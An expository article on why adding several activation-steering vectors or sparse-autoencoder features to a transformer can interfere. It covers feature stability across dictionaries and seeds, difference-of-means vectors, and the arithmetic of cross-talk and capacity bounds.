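# Combining sparse features in transformers: why it can be unstable and what that means for activation steering

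## What it means to combine features in a transformer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding vectors to its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. A single vector can switch a reply into German, shorten it or push it towards a topic. The simplest way to combine several of these effects is to add their vectors together. This sometimes works, but one effect can also weaken another, or the text can become incoherent.

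In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to steer four chat models to answer English questions briefly and in German. They asked one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. With both the German and brevity vectors added, it produced "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (vaccine protects against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain). Kang and colleagues list this answer among their successes. It is brief and in German, but it contains two wrong articles and leaves out herd immunity.

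### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of n numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take a linear projection of the stream as input, compute something from it, and add the result back. For one token, then,

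hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the stream on entry to layer l and fₗ is everything that layer adds. At any depth the stream is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Its width n runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

This design makes steering easy. A steering vector is added to the stream just as a layer's output is, and it persists until a later layer removes it. The model would behave the same if we rotated the whole stream along with the matrices that connect to it, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a property such as "German". If the property has a simple location at all, it is more likely to be a direction, which is a particular mixture of all n coordinates.

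That it does have such a location is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

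h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

with xᵢ the value of feature i and dᵢ its feature direction. The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

How much of this is true depends on the version of the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version survives largely because it is hard to refute. A third, causal version includes the claim that adding a vector changes the concept, which steering requires, but the theory behind it covers only a model's last layer, and steering usually happens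 well before that. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, feature definition and dataset are specified. For someone who wants a particular model to answer briefly in German, evidence for a "German direction" in another model, or at another layer of the same one, is therefore a reason to try one but gives little assurance that it will work.

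### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but language has far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The possible number of these nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. Because they overlap, however, when one feature is active, the readings along its neighbours' directions are no longer exactly zero.

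*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features represented as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is on, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, removes the two errors and recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are on equally, their vectors sum to zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from the one where all three are off.

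The intermediate case, with two features on, is the one that resembles steering. The readings are ½, ½ and −1. Rectification sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves the correct two features on, each at half its proper value. If the overlaps had been positive, those two readings would have been too high, and the third feature would have seemed to be on as well.

Superposition causes little interference as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input, so collisions are rare. Someone who adds several directions at once creates collisions on purpose. An example with three vectors in a plane can't show whether adding two or three directions, among many thousands, causes enough interference to matter. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how far their toy networks resemble real ones.

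### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network the feature directions are there to inspect. In a trained language model nobody knows them in advance, and researchers estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of m, with m much larger than n. It has an encoder and a decoder:

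z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder turns the n numbers of h into m feature activations z. Its function σ, often a ReLU (which is rectification by another name), sets most of them to zero. The decoder then builds the approximation ĥ from the features that remain. Column i of D is the decoder direction dᵢ, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when feature i is active. Training, in the form that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) sets out, minimises

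‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the summed size of the feature activations. The coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and having few active features. A feature is active when its encoder reading exceeds a threshold β. With a ReLU, β is the negative of the feature's bias in b.

Each feature thus has two sets of weights, the encoder weights that detect it and the decoder weights that write it back. People steer with the decoder weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains that these serve to generate the activation, whereas encoder weights serve to discriminate and may therefore reflect signals other than the feature.

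### Making one steering vector

The two common kinds of steering vector are SAE decoder directions and differences of activations. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original form of the second kind, which subtracts the residual stream at one layer for one prompt from that for a contrasting prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding a wedding vector made this way at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older model, raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. A vector made from a single pair also reflects incidental details of its wording, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise.

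Kang and colleagues use the averaged form. At layer l they compute the mean activation μ for each of two conditions, always at the last token before the model starts its answer, and take

v = μ_a − μ_b

For the German vector, the two conditions are 260 German and 260 English texts. For the brevity vector, they are 540 prompts with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". Each vector v is then scaled to length 1, so the size of the intervention depends only on the steering strength α.

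The meaning of each kind of vector is uncertain for a different reason. A difference of means is based on a property somebody chose, but it also contains whatever else separates the two sets of prompts. In the brevity pairs, for example, one prompt always has an extra sentence at the end. A decoder direction is learned without labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what it represents.

Either way the intervention is the same. At the chosen layer, h becomes

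h + αv

and the model carries on from there. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) applies this formula to a decoder direction, with v = dᵢ. SAEs also allow a variant, clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at α whatever it was before. If the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place, clamping amounts to adding (α − zᵢ)dᵢ, an amount that changes from token to token. Results from clamping and from plain addition at "the same strength" are therefore not directly comparable.

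### Adding several

Feature composition, in the sense that matters for steering, extends the formula to k vectors:

h + Σ αᵢvᵢ = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

For an answer that is both German and brief, k is 2. Turner and colleagues hoped for such combinations from the start. They suspected that steering could activate a model's eloquence and mathematical ability together, even though a model that had never seen eloquent mathematical prose might not produce it in response to any prompt.

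The formula describes vectors added at one layer. One can also add each vector at its own layer, and Kang and colleagues do so, since in their models language responds best to earlier layers and brevity to middle ones. The two procedures are easy to confuse, because both go by the name of adding vectors. Suppose v₁, for German, enters early and v₂, for brevity, some layers later. By then the layers in between have already worked on a stream that contains v₁, and their outputs have changed. Where the unsteered model would have had h at the later layer, the steered one has

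h + α₁v₁ + r + α₂v₂

The term r contains all the changes in the intermediate layers' outputs. It may account for much of what makes the reply German, for instance if those layers respond to v₁ by switching to German vocabulary. Checking only the geometry of v₁ and v₂ leaves out r, so it describes the one-layer sum better than the staggered one.

### What "instability" can mean

Papers on combined steering use "unstable", "interference" and "collapse" for at least three different things.

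One is purely geometric. The combined vector has some component along the direction of an inactive feature, a dictionary feature outside the chosen set. For inactive feature j this component is

Σ αᵢ⟨vᵢ, dⱼ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Shi and colleagues call the corresponding part of a readout cross-talk, to distinguish it from the signal one wants. If it lifts the reading past the threshold β, a feature that nobody chose appears to be on. One can calculate all of this from the vectors and the dictionary, without generating a word of text.

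Another question is whether the features' effects on the output add up after the layers following the intervention have processed them. One can test this by measuring an output, such as the log-probability of a German first word, with no vector, with each vector alone, and with both. The effects are additive if the change from both equals the sum of the two single changes, and any difference is an interaction. Effects can interact even though the SAE's decoder is linear, because the rest of the model still has to process the sum and can make features reinforce or suppress each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) proves that additivity holds if the measured output is an affine function of the activation (a constant plus a weighted sum of its entries) over the states tested, but nothing in a transformer's design ensures this.

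A user would notice the last of these, because the reply loses one of its intended properties or stops making sense. Kang and colleagues score language with a classifier, brevity by how much shorter the reply is than the unsteered one, and relevance and coherence together with another language model as judge. They need the judge because a reply cut down to nonsense would score very well on brevity.

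Overlap can cause interaction, and interaction can ruin the text, but interaction can also occur without overlap, and text can be ruined without interaction. For example, a neuron in a later layer might compute ReLU(g + s − 1.5), where g and s are the readings along a German and a brevity direction exactly at right angles. Raising either reading alone from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0, but raising both gives 0.5, so the two interact without any geometric overlap. Overlap can also occur without interaction. If two vectors both overlap with inactive features and the rest of the model responds in an affine way, each vector has side effects, but their combined effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

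Vectors can also interact without harming the text. If the German vector alone makes a German reply almost certain, a second vector that also favours German can add almost nothing, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but the answer is fine. Bad text is also weak evidence of interaction, because one vector can produce it alone. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) applies a vector for only one concept at a time, and sets the range of strengths so that the largest values give incoherent text or broken images. A single vector can also affect other features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies how steering one SAE feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B affects others at layer 16. So the clipped answer about vaccines does not by itself show that the German and brevity vectors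 interfered. One would first have to see what each vector did alone, at the same layer and strength.

Zhou (2026) makes the strongest claim in this area in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*. Zhou argues that rectification causes interference to accumulate, and that control collapses abruptly once the compositional density γ = k/n passes a critical value, which depends on the expansion factor δ = m/n. Zhou derives this from overlap with inactive features, or "ghost features", but separate evidence is needed to show that this overlap leads to the incoherent output the theory is meant to explain.

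## Choosing features that are stable and steerable on their own

A combined intervention has the faults of every vector in it. If a German vector works on only two prompts in three, adding a brevity vector is unlikely to make it more reliable, and makes it harder to tell which vector failed. It therefore makes sense to test each candidate alone first.

### What counts as one feature

The penalty that keeps an SAE sparse also distorts the features it learns. One distortion is splitting, in which a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example involving base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Steering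 with only one of the three targets only part of the property.

Absorption causes a general feature to stay off on some inputs where it should be active. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is. Training can therefore build the S direction into the decoder direction for "short" and leave the general feature off for that word. The general feature then works on nearly every S word, with exceptions that are missing from its label, and steering with the "short" feature also pushes the model towards S words.

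Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary yields what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, as many researchers had hoped. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary one at a time into a smaller one. Features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features with closer matches tended to increase the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured.

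A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, tested whether features break down further. It split the direction for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. Features combine in this way because the sparsity penalty favours having fewer of them active at once. With three colours and three shapes, for example, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active.

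The number of features being combined therefore depends on the dictionary. Adding "blue" and "square" from the small dictionary means k = 2, while adding "blue square" from the large one means k = 1, although the vector added may be nearly the same. Zhou's compositional density k/n is thus defined only relative to a particular dictionary. Choosing a single feature also doesn't rule out composition, since "Einstein" may include some of "Germany". Leask and colleagues think SAEs may still be useful and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. A feature can still serve as a component in practice, provided one names the dictionary and tests what the feature does.

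### How features change with the training seed

Even at a fixed size, two training runs can produce different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the random initialisation. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, which keep the 64 largest activations per token. For each feature in one reference run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the reference features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

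Unstable features are mostly not the ones people want to steer with. They tend to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for stable features. They also have less effect on the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features did much less damage to next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many to account for unstable features being active less often. However, this experiment removes features at their natural strength. A direction that has little effect when removed could still have a large effect when added at ten times that strength.

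The individual directions of unstable features differ from run to run, but the space they span together stays similar, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic dataset by confining 20 of 100 true features to a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, whereas the directions they learned within the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of axes describe a plane equally well. The experiment can't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way, but where one does, its decoder direction is one of several possible mixtures, and neighbouring features carry the rest of the property.

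The share of unstable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. In ReLU SAEs with the standard penalty and about 62 active features per token, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the reconstructions captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, came closer to combining stability with accurate reconstruction, with 3.4% of features unstable and 88% of the variance captured. More training reduced the unstable share in TopK SAEs until it levelled off at about 8%.

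A plausible label can't replace this kind of test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatic feature descriptions could still score well.

### Predicting the strength a feature needs

A stable feature may still be hard to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether this can be predicted from the decoder weights, without running the model. For each feature, they tried a grid of steering strengths up to 20 and found the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with two measures of how close other decoder directions are to the feature's own. Maximum cosine is the feature's highest cosine with any other decoder direction, and neighbour density is its mean cosine with the 50 nearest.

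The table gives the rank correlations with the strength needed, among features that reached the threshold. A negative value means crowded features needed less strength.

| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Neighbour density | Maximum cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 65,536 | −0.435 | −0.404 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 16,384 | −0.512 | −0.425 |
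| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 16,384 | −0.125 | −0.150 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 16,384 | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 131,072 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 131,072 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 32,768 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The correlations for layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B are not statistically significant, and steering there often produced degenerate text. The relationship is moderate elsewhere in Gemma and weak in Llama. It also applies only to the order of the features. Regressions on the two decoder measures and a co-activation measure explained almost none of the variation in the strength itself. The measures can help decide which features to try first, but finding the right strength still requires running the model.

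On Qwen3-8B, even the ordering does not hold. The correlations across all 113 features were positive, at about 0.28, because the 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones. Among the other 98, there was no relationship. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen SAE's training, which chose the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens (BatchTopK) and filtered out certain extreme activations. The BatchTopK part of that explanation seems incomplete, since their Llama SAE also used it and had negative correlations.

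Khan and colleagues' explanation of why crowding helps should worry anyone planning to combine features. Adding one direction also pushes activations along neighbouring directions, and if those also promote refusal, the target needs less strength. In their data, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. A feature can therefore need little strength because steering it moves many others. The study tested only refusal and did not measure side effects, so a low required strength is not evidence that a feature has few of them.

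### Scores, neighbours and labels

Most people choose the features with the highest statistical scores rather than starting from the decoder. One such score is the difference in a feature's mean activation between texts with and without the property. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* gives evidence that choosing by score misses useful features. One experiment on Gemma-2-2B kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100.

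The proposed remedy goes down the ranking and adds each high-scoring feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from a wider pool of candidates, giving less weight to less similar neighbours. The reason is that a property may be split across several features, and one may score highly while another, equally useful for steering, scores poorly. Across two models, three tasks and four scores, adding neighbours raised success rates in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and by 1.2 points or less in half of them. The evidence favours including neighbours, but the gains are usually small and were measured with large sets of features. It doesn't show that a neighbour would work better than the top-scoring feature when steering with only one.

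Choosing features by their labels is riskier. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's SAE steering results using a public SAE for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The basic method worked. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

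That layer has five coffee features, however, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral changed "coffin" to "casket".

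A feature's effect also changed unpredictably with steering strength. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced a mention of coffee at strength 5 and a cup of hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8. Ronge and colleagues selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. Each is also a single sampled continuation, so the soccer answer could be a chance result of disturbing the model slightly. Still, the examples show that neither a label nor one successful demonstration is enough to qualify a feature for steering.

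### Difference-of-means vectors

The geometry of the training activations can help predict when a steering vector made from pairs of prompts will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each on 500 multiple-choice questions. Steering made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the behaviour.

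Two measures predicted which vectors would be unreliable. One is directional agreement, the average of cos(Δᵢ, v), where Δᵢ is the difference between pair i's activations with and without the behaviour, and v is the mean of these differences. If agreement is low, the differences point in different directions and their mean represents few of them well.

The other is separability. Braun projected all the activations onto the line along v and computed

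d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A low d′ means that the two groups overlap along the very direction used for steering. Both measures correlated significantly, across the 36 behaviours, with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

High agreement among pairs can be misleading when it comes from the prompts' wording. Braun also built vectors from pairs that differed in an added instruction, using the activations just before the answer. Agreement was much higher among these pairs, but the vectors steered no better overall. Kang and colleagues' brevity vector comes from pairs of this kind, so high agreement among them would be weak evidence that it steers well. The measures are more useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format.

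### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Running a difference-of-means vector through an SAE can give a misleading picture of which features the vector contains. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tests this with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 4888 was the most active, with an activation of 95.04. It was also the most active for a vector of zeros, at 89.06.

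The encoder's bias causes this. Ordinary activations at this layer have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the text, and the SAE has learned a bias of about +86 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes that shared component, so when the SAE processes the difference, the uncancelled bias makes the feature strongly active. Scaling the difference up to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because scaling can't restore the component that subtraction removed.

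Rectification causes a separate error because a steering vector works partly by reducing features, and an SAE can't represent negative amounts. Among the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set, and the SAE sets such features to zero. It can also produce spurious positive activations. The vector pointed away from feature 14004, whose cosine with feature 3517 is −0.82. The SAE therefore gave feature 3517 a positive activation, although that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts.

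Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the two sets of activations separately, then subtracting the feature activations. This keeps the inputs similar to those the SAE was trained on and allows negative values, but it introduces the SAE's reconstruction error twice. They left testing it to later work. The result is a guess about what the vector contains until someone shows that a vector rebuilt this way steers like the original.

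### Checks before combining

The easiest check on an SAE feature is to read a range of texts on which it is active, along with texts containing words that are spelled similarly but unrelated in meaning, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature. Listing the other features in the layer with similar labels or directions also helps, because the property may be spread over several of them. If a second dictionary exists for the same layer, a matching feature there is weaker evidence of stability than a match across seeds, but training more SAEs takes a lot of compute. The cosine similarity cutoff for a match needs some care, since Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for a set of Gemma SAEs.

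One can check a difference-of-means vector by computing agreement and d′, then recomputing the vector from random subsets of the pairs to see how much its direction changes. In Braun's data, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours. If the direction still varies a lot with 100 pairs, more pairs may help, or the behaviour may not have a single direction.

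Each vector then has to be tested alone, at the layer planned for the combination. Khan and colleagues first discard features that barely change the next-token probabilities, meaning that the absolute changes sum to less than 0.01. Of the 300 candidates they started with for each SAE, all passed in Llama, but only 113 passed in Qwen3-8B and between 75 and 100 in the Gemma models. The features that pass need to be tested at a range of strengths on new prompts, with several samples at each strength. Khan and colleagues count a reply as degenerate if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or is very improbable under the unsteered model. The five-token rule would need changing for a brevity vector, since a very short reply can be a success there.

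The sweep should record the lowest strength that works, the strength at which the text breaks down, and the share of prompts that move the wrong way. It should also measure the properties that the other vectors will target, such as reply length under the German vector alone and reply language under the brevity vector alone. Without those figures, nobody can tell later whether the two vectors interact. If a feature works at one strength but fails at a slightly higher one, there is little room to add a second vector. An example is a feature that gives coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6.

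## Estimating overlap between the chosen features

Once each vector works alone, one can calculate the interference that their sum would cause. For k decoder directions of length 1, added at strengths αᵢ, the interference on inactive feature j is

Iⱼ = Σ αᵢ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩

With a single feature, the shift is the feature's strength times one cosine. Khan and colleagues use this shift to explain why crowded features need less strength. With several features, the shift is a sum of such terms, which can cancel or reinforce one another. How many features one can safely combine depends mostly on which happens.

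### Random directions

In the simplest case, the directions are random and every strength is 1. If we rotate the space so that dⱼ lies along the first axis, the cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ is the first coordinate of dᵢ. The squares of dᵢ's n coordinates sum to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine is distributed symmetrically around 0, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For a stream of width n = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

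The interference Iⱼ is a sum of k such cosines. The variances of independent terms add, so Iⱼ has variance k/n and standard deviation √(k/n). The standard deviation grows only with the square root of k because positive and negative cosines partly cancel.

A dictionary has thousands of inactive features, however, and some get much more than the typical amount. Iⱼ is close to normally distributed, and the largest of m such values lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero:

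largest interference ≈ √(2k ln m / n)

Setting this equal to the activation threshold β gives the number of features one can combine before some inactive feature passes it:

k ≈ β²n / (2 ln m)

With n = 4,096 and m = 32,768, the limit is about 2 active features at β = 0.1 and about 49 at β = 0.5. Around the limit, the first inactive feature is likely to exceed β, and steadily more do so as k increases. At β = 0.1, the expected number is about 4 for k = 3 and about 700 for k = 10. At k = 40, about 16% of inactive features exceed 0.1, but the chance that any exceeds 0.5 is less than 1%. Zhou's critical density comes from a different argument, about cones of directions, and does not involve β.

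Steering strengths are often well above 1. If every strength is α, interference grows by a factor of α and the limit becomes β²n/(2α² ln m). At β = 0.5, raising the strength from 1 to 5 lowers the limit from 49 features to 2. The intended effect on the chosen features also grows by a factor of α, so the ratio of intended to unintended effect stays the same, but the limit still falls because the threshold is fixed.

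Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaces this rough estimate with a guarantee. For random directions, the chance that |Iⱼ| reaches β is at most 2 exp(−nβ²/2k). Adding up these chances over the whole dictionary shows that the total risk is at most p if

n ≥ (2k/β²) ln(2m/p)

For p = 1% and β = 0.5, the bound allows 32 features in the example dictionary. This is lower than 49 because the bound is conservative and covers interference of both signs. It also covers the chosen features, each of which receives interference from the other k − 1. A usable threshold must be above the largest reading of any inactive feature and below the smallest reading of any chosen one.

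Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features and 24 of them active. Where failures were rare, a normal approximation closely predicted the failure rates. The simulation used random directions, so this confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that it applies to a trained model.

### Directions with a common neighbour

Suppose instead that every chosen feature has a cosine of 0.15 with the same inactive feature. The overlaps then add without cancelling, so k features at strength 1 produce interference of 0.15k. With three features the interference is 0.45, and a fourth raises it to 0.60, past a threshold of 0.5. The table compares this with random directions in the example dictionary.

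| Features combined (k) | Typical, random directions | Largest, random directions | Shared cosine of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.00 |

By 16 features, the unwanted push of 2.40 is larger than the push of 1 that each chosen feature gets from its own vector. If the chosen directions are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √k and can't push any feature by more than √k. The unwanted push therefore can't keep growing as 0.15k beyond 44 features, but it causes problems well before then. Widening the stream doesn't help unless the cosines also shrink, because 0.15k doesn't depend on n.

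In a random dictionary of this width, a cosine of 0.15 would be nearly ten standard deviations from zero and practically never occur. Learned dictionaries contain far larger cosines. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the cosines between decoder directions and their nearest neighbours are well above what random directions would give. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

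Averages hide this. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that the inner products between features in standard SAEs for vision models cluster sharply around zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 of them output weights from MLP blocks. When m exceeds n, the mean squared cross-talk of any linear readout, scaled so that each feature reads its own value correctly, is at least

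(m − n) / (n(m − 1))

Random directions came within 0.05% of this floor. The published matrices were 0.55% to 20% above it, even with the best linear readout for each. An excess of 20% raises the typical size of the cross-talk by less than a tenth.

The difference was clearer in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before there is some feature that no linear rule with a threshold can always detect. All 40 matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random matrices of the same shape. The worst case allows any feature values, though, so features may be easier to detect in a typical combination. When SAEs were trained on a copy of the model with random weights, their cross-talk was within 0.65% of the floor in all ten layers compared, so the extra overlap seems to come from what the model has learned.

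None of these figures measures how often the features people want to combine share an inactive neighbour. The Babel function comes closer. For a given r, it is the largest sum of absolute cosines between any r features and one other feature. At r = k, this is the most interference that any k features, each added or subtracted at strength 1, can cause on another feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to compare image dictionaries. Among SAEs with a one-step encoder, ReLU SAEs had the highest values and TopK SAEs the lowest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU SAEs also had almost no features that were unstable across seeds, so the most stable type may be worse for overlap.

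### How many features can be read back

Research on capacity uses the same arithmetic to find how wide a layer must be. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a linear readout, which takes the inner product of the activation with one fixed vector per feature. The readout must recover every feature's value to within a given error, whichever k of the m features are active. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that any linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

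The quadratic term comes from allowing for the worst set of k features. If β is the permitted error and every cosine in the dictionary is below β/k, then k of them can't add up to more than β, even if all have the same sign. Random directions have a coherence below μ once n is of order (ln m)/μ², so setting μ = β/k gives n of order k²(ln m)/β². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, some feature must have 2k others that each change its reading by more than β/k. At least k of those shift the reading in the same direction, so activating them together raises the error above β.

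Vompa's result needs a width of only order k log m because the set of features is fixed without regard to their directions. The features' cosines with an inactive feature then don't tend to share a sign, so they mostly cancel. This guarantee holds with high probability for that one set, whereas Garg and colleagues' guarantee has to hold for all sets at once. The difference is large even in the random example dictionary. When about 49 features are picked without regard to direction, their total overlap with an inactive feature stays below 0.5, but the nine nearest neighbours of a typical inactive feature would have a total overlap with it of about 0.52.

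People who steer choose features by meaning, and features with related meanings often have related directions. Their choices therefore fall somewhere between random sets and sets picked to all push one inactive feature. For five features that all make a reply more formal, it is safer to assume that interference grows in proportion to k. For features as different as German and brevity, √k is a reasonable starting guess, but it still needs checking.

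A nonlinear decoder can do better even in the worst case. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every set of k features. One method chooses the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that produce the observed activation exactly. This removes spurious readings, because the active features already account for the whole activation.

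Rectification alone doesn't give this advantage. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU and a bias to each linear readout barely changes the worst-case width. A ReLU can still help on average, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. They store two features in a single dimension, and as the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, whereas a linear decoder misses at least half. If the features' directions are +1 and −1, rectification separates them when only one is on, but they cancel when both are on equally. Such cancellation is too rare in sparse data to affect the average much, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

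A standard SAE encoder applies one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so it has the limits of linear readout. Vompa compared a TopK encoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B with matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100 with TopK and by 0.041 with matching pursuit. Vompa's own method, which revises all the feature values together, made little difference after four rounds and did worse than TopK after eight or sixteen.

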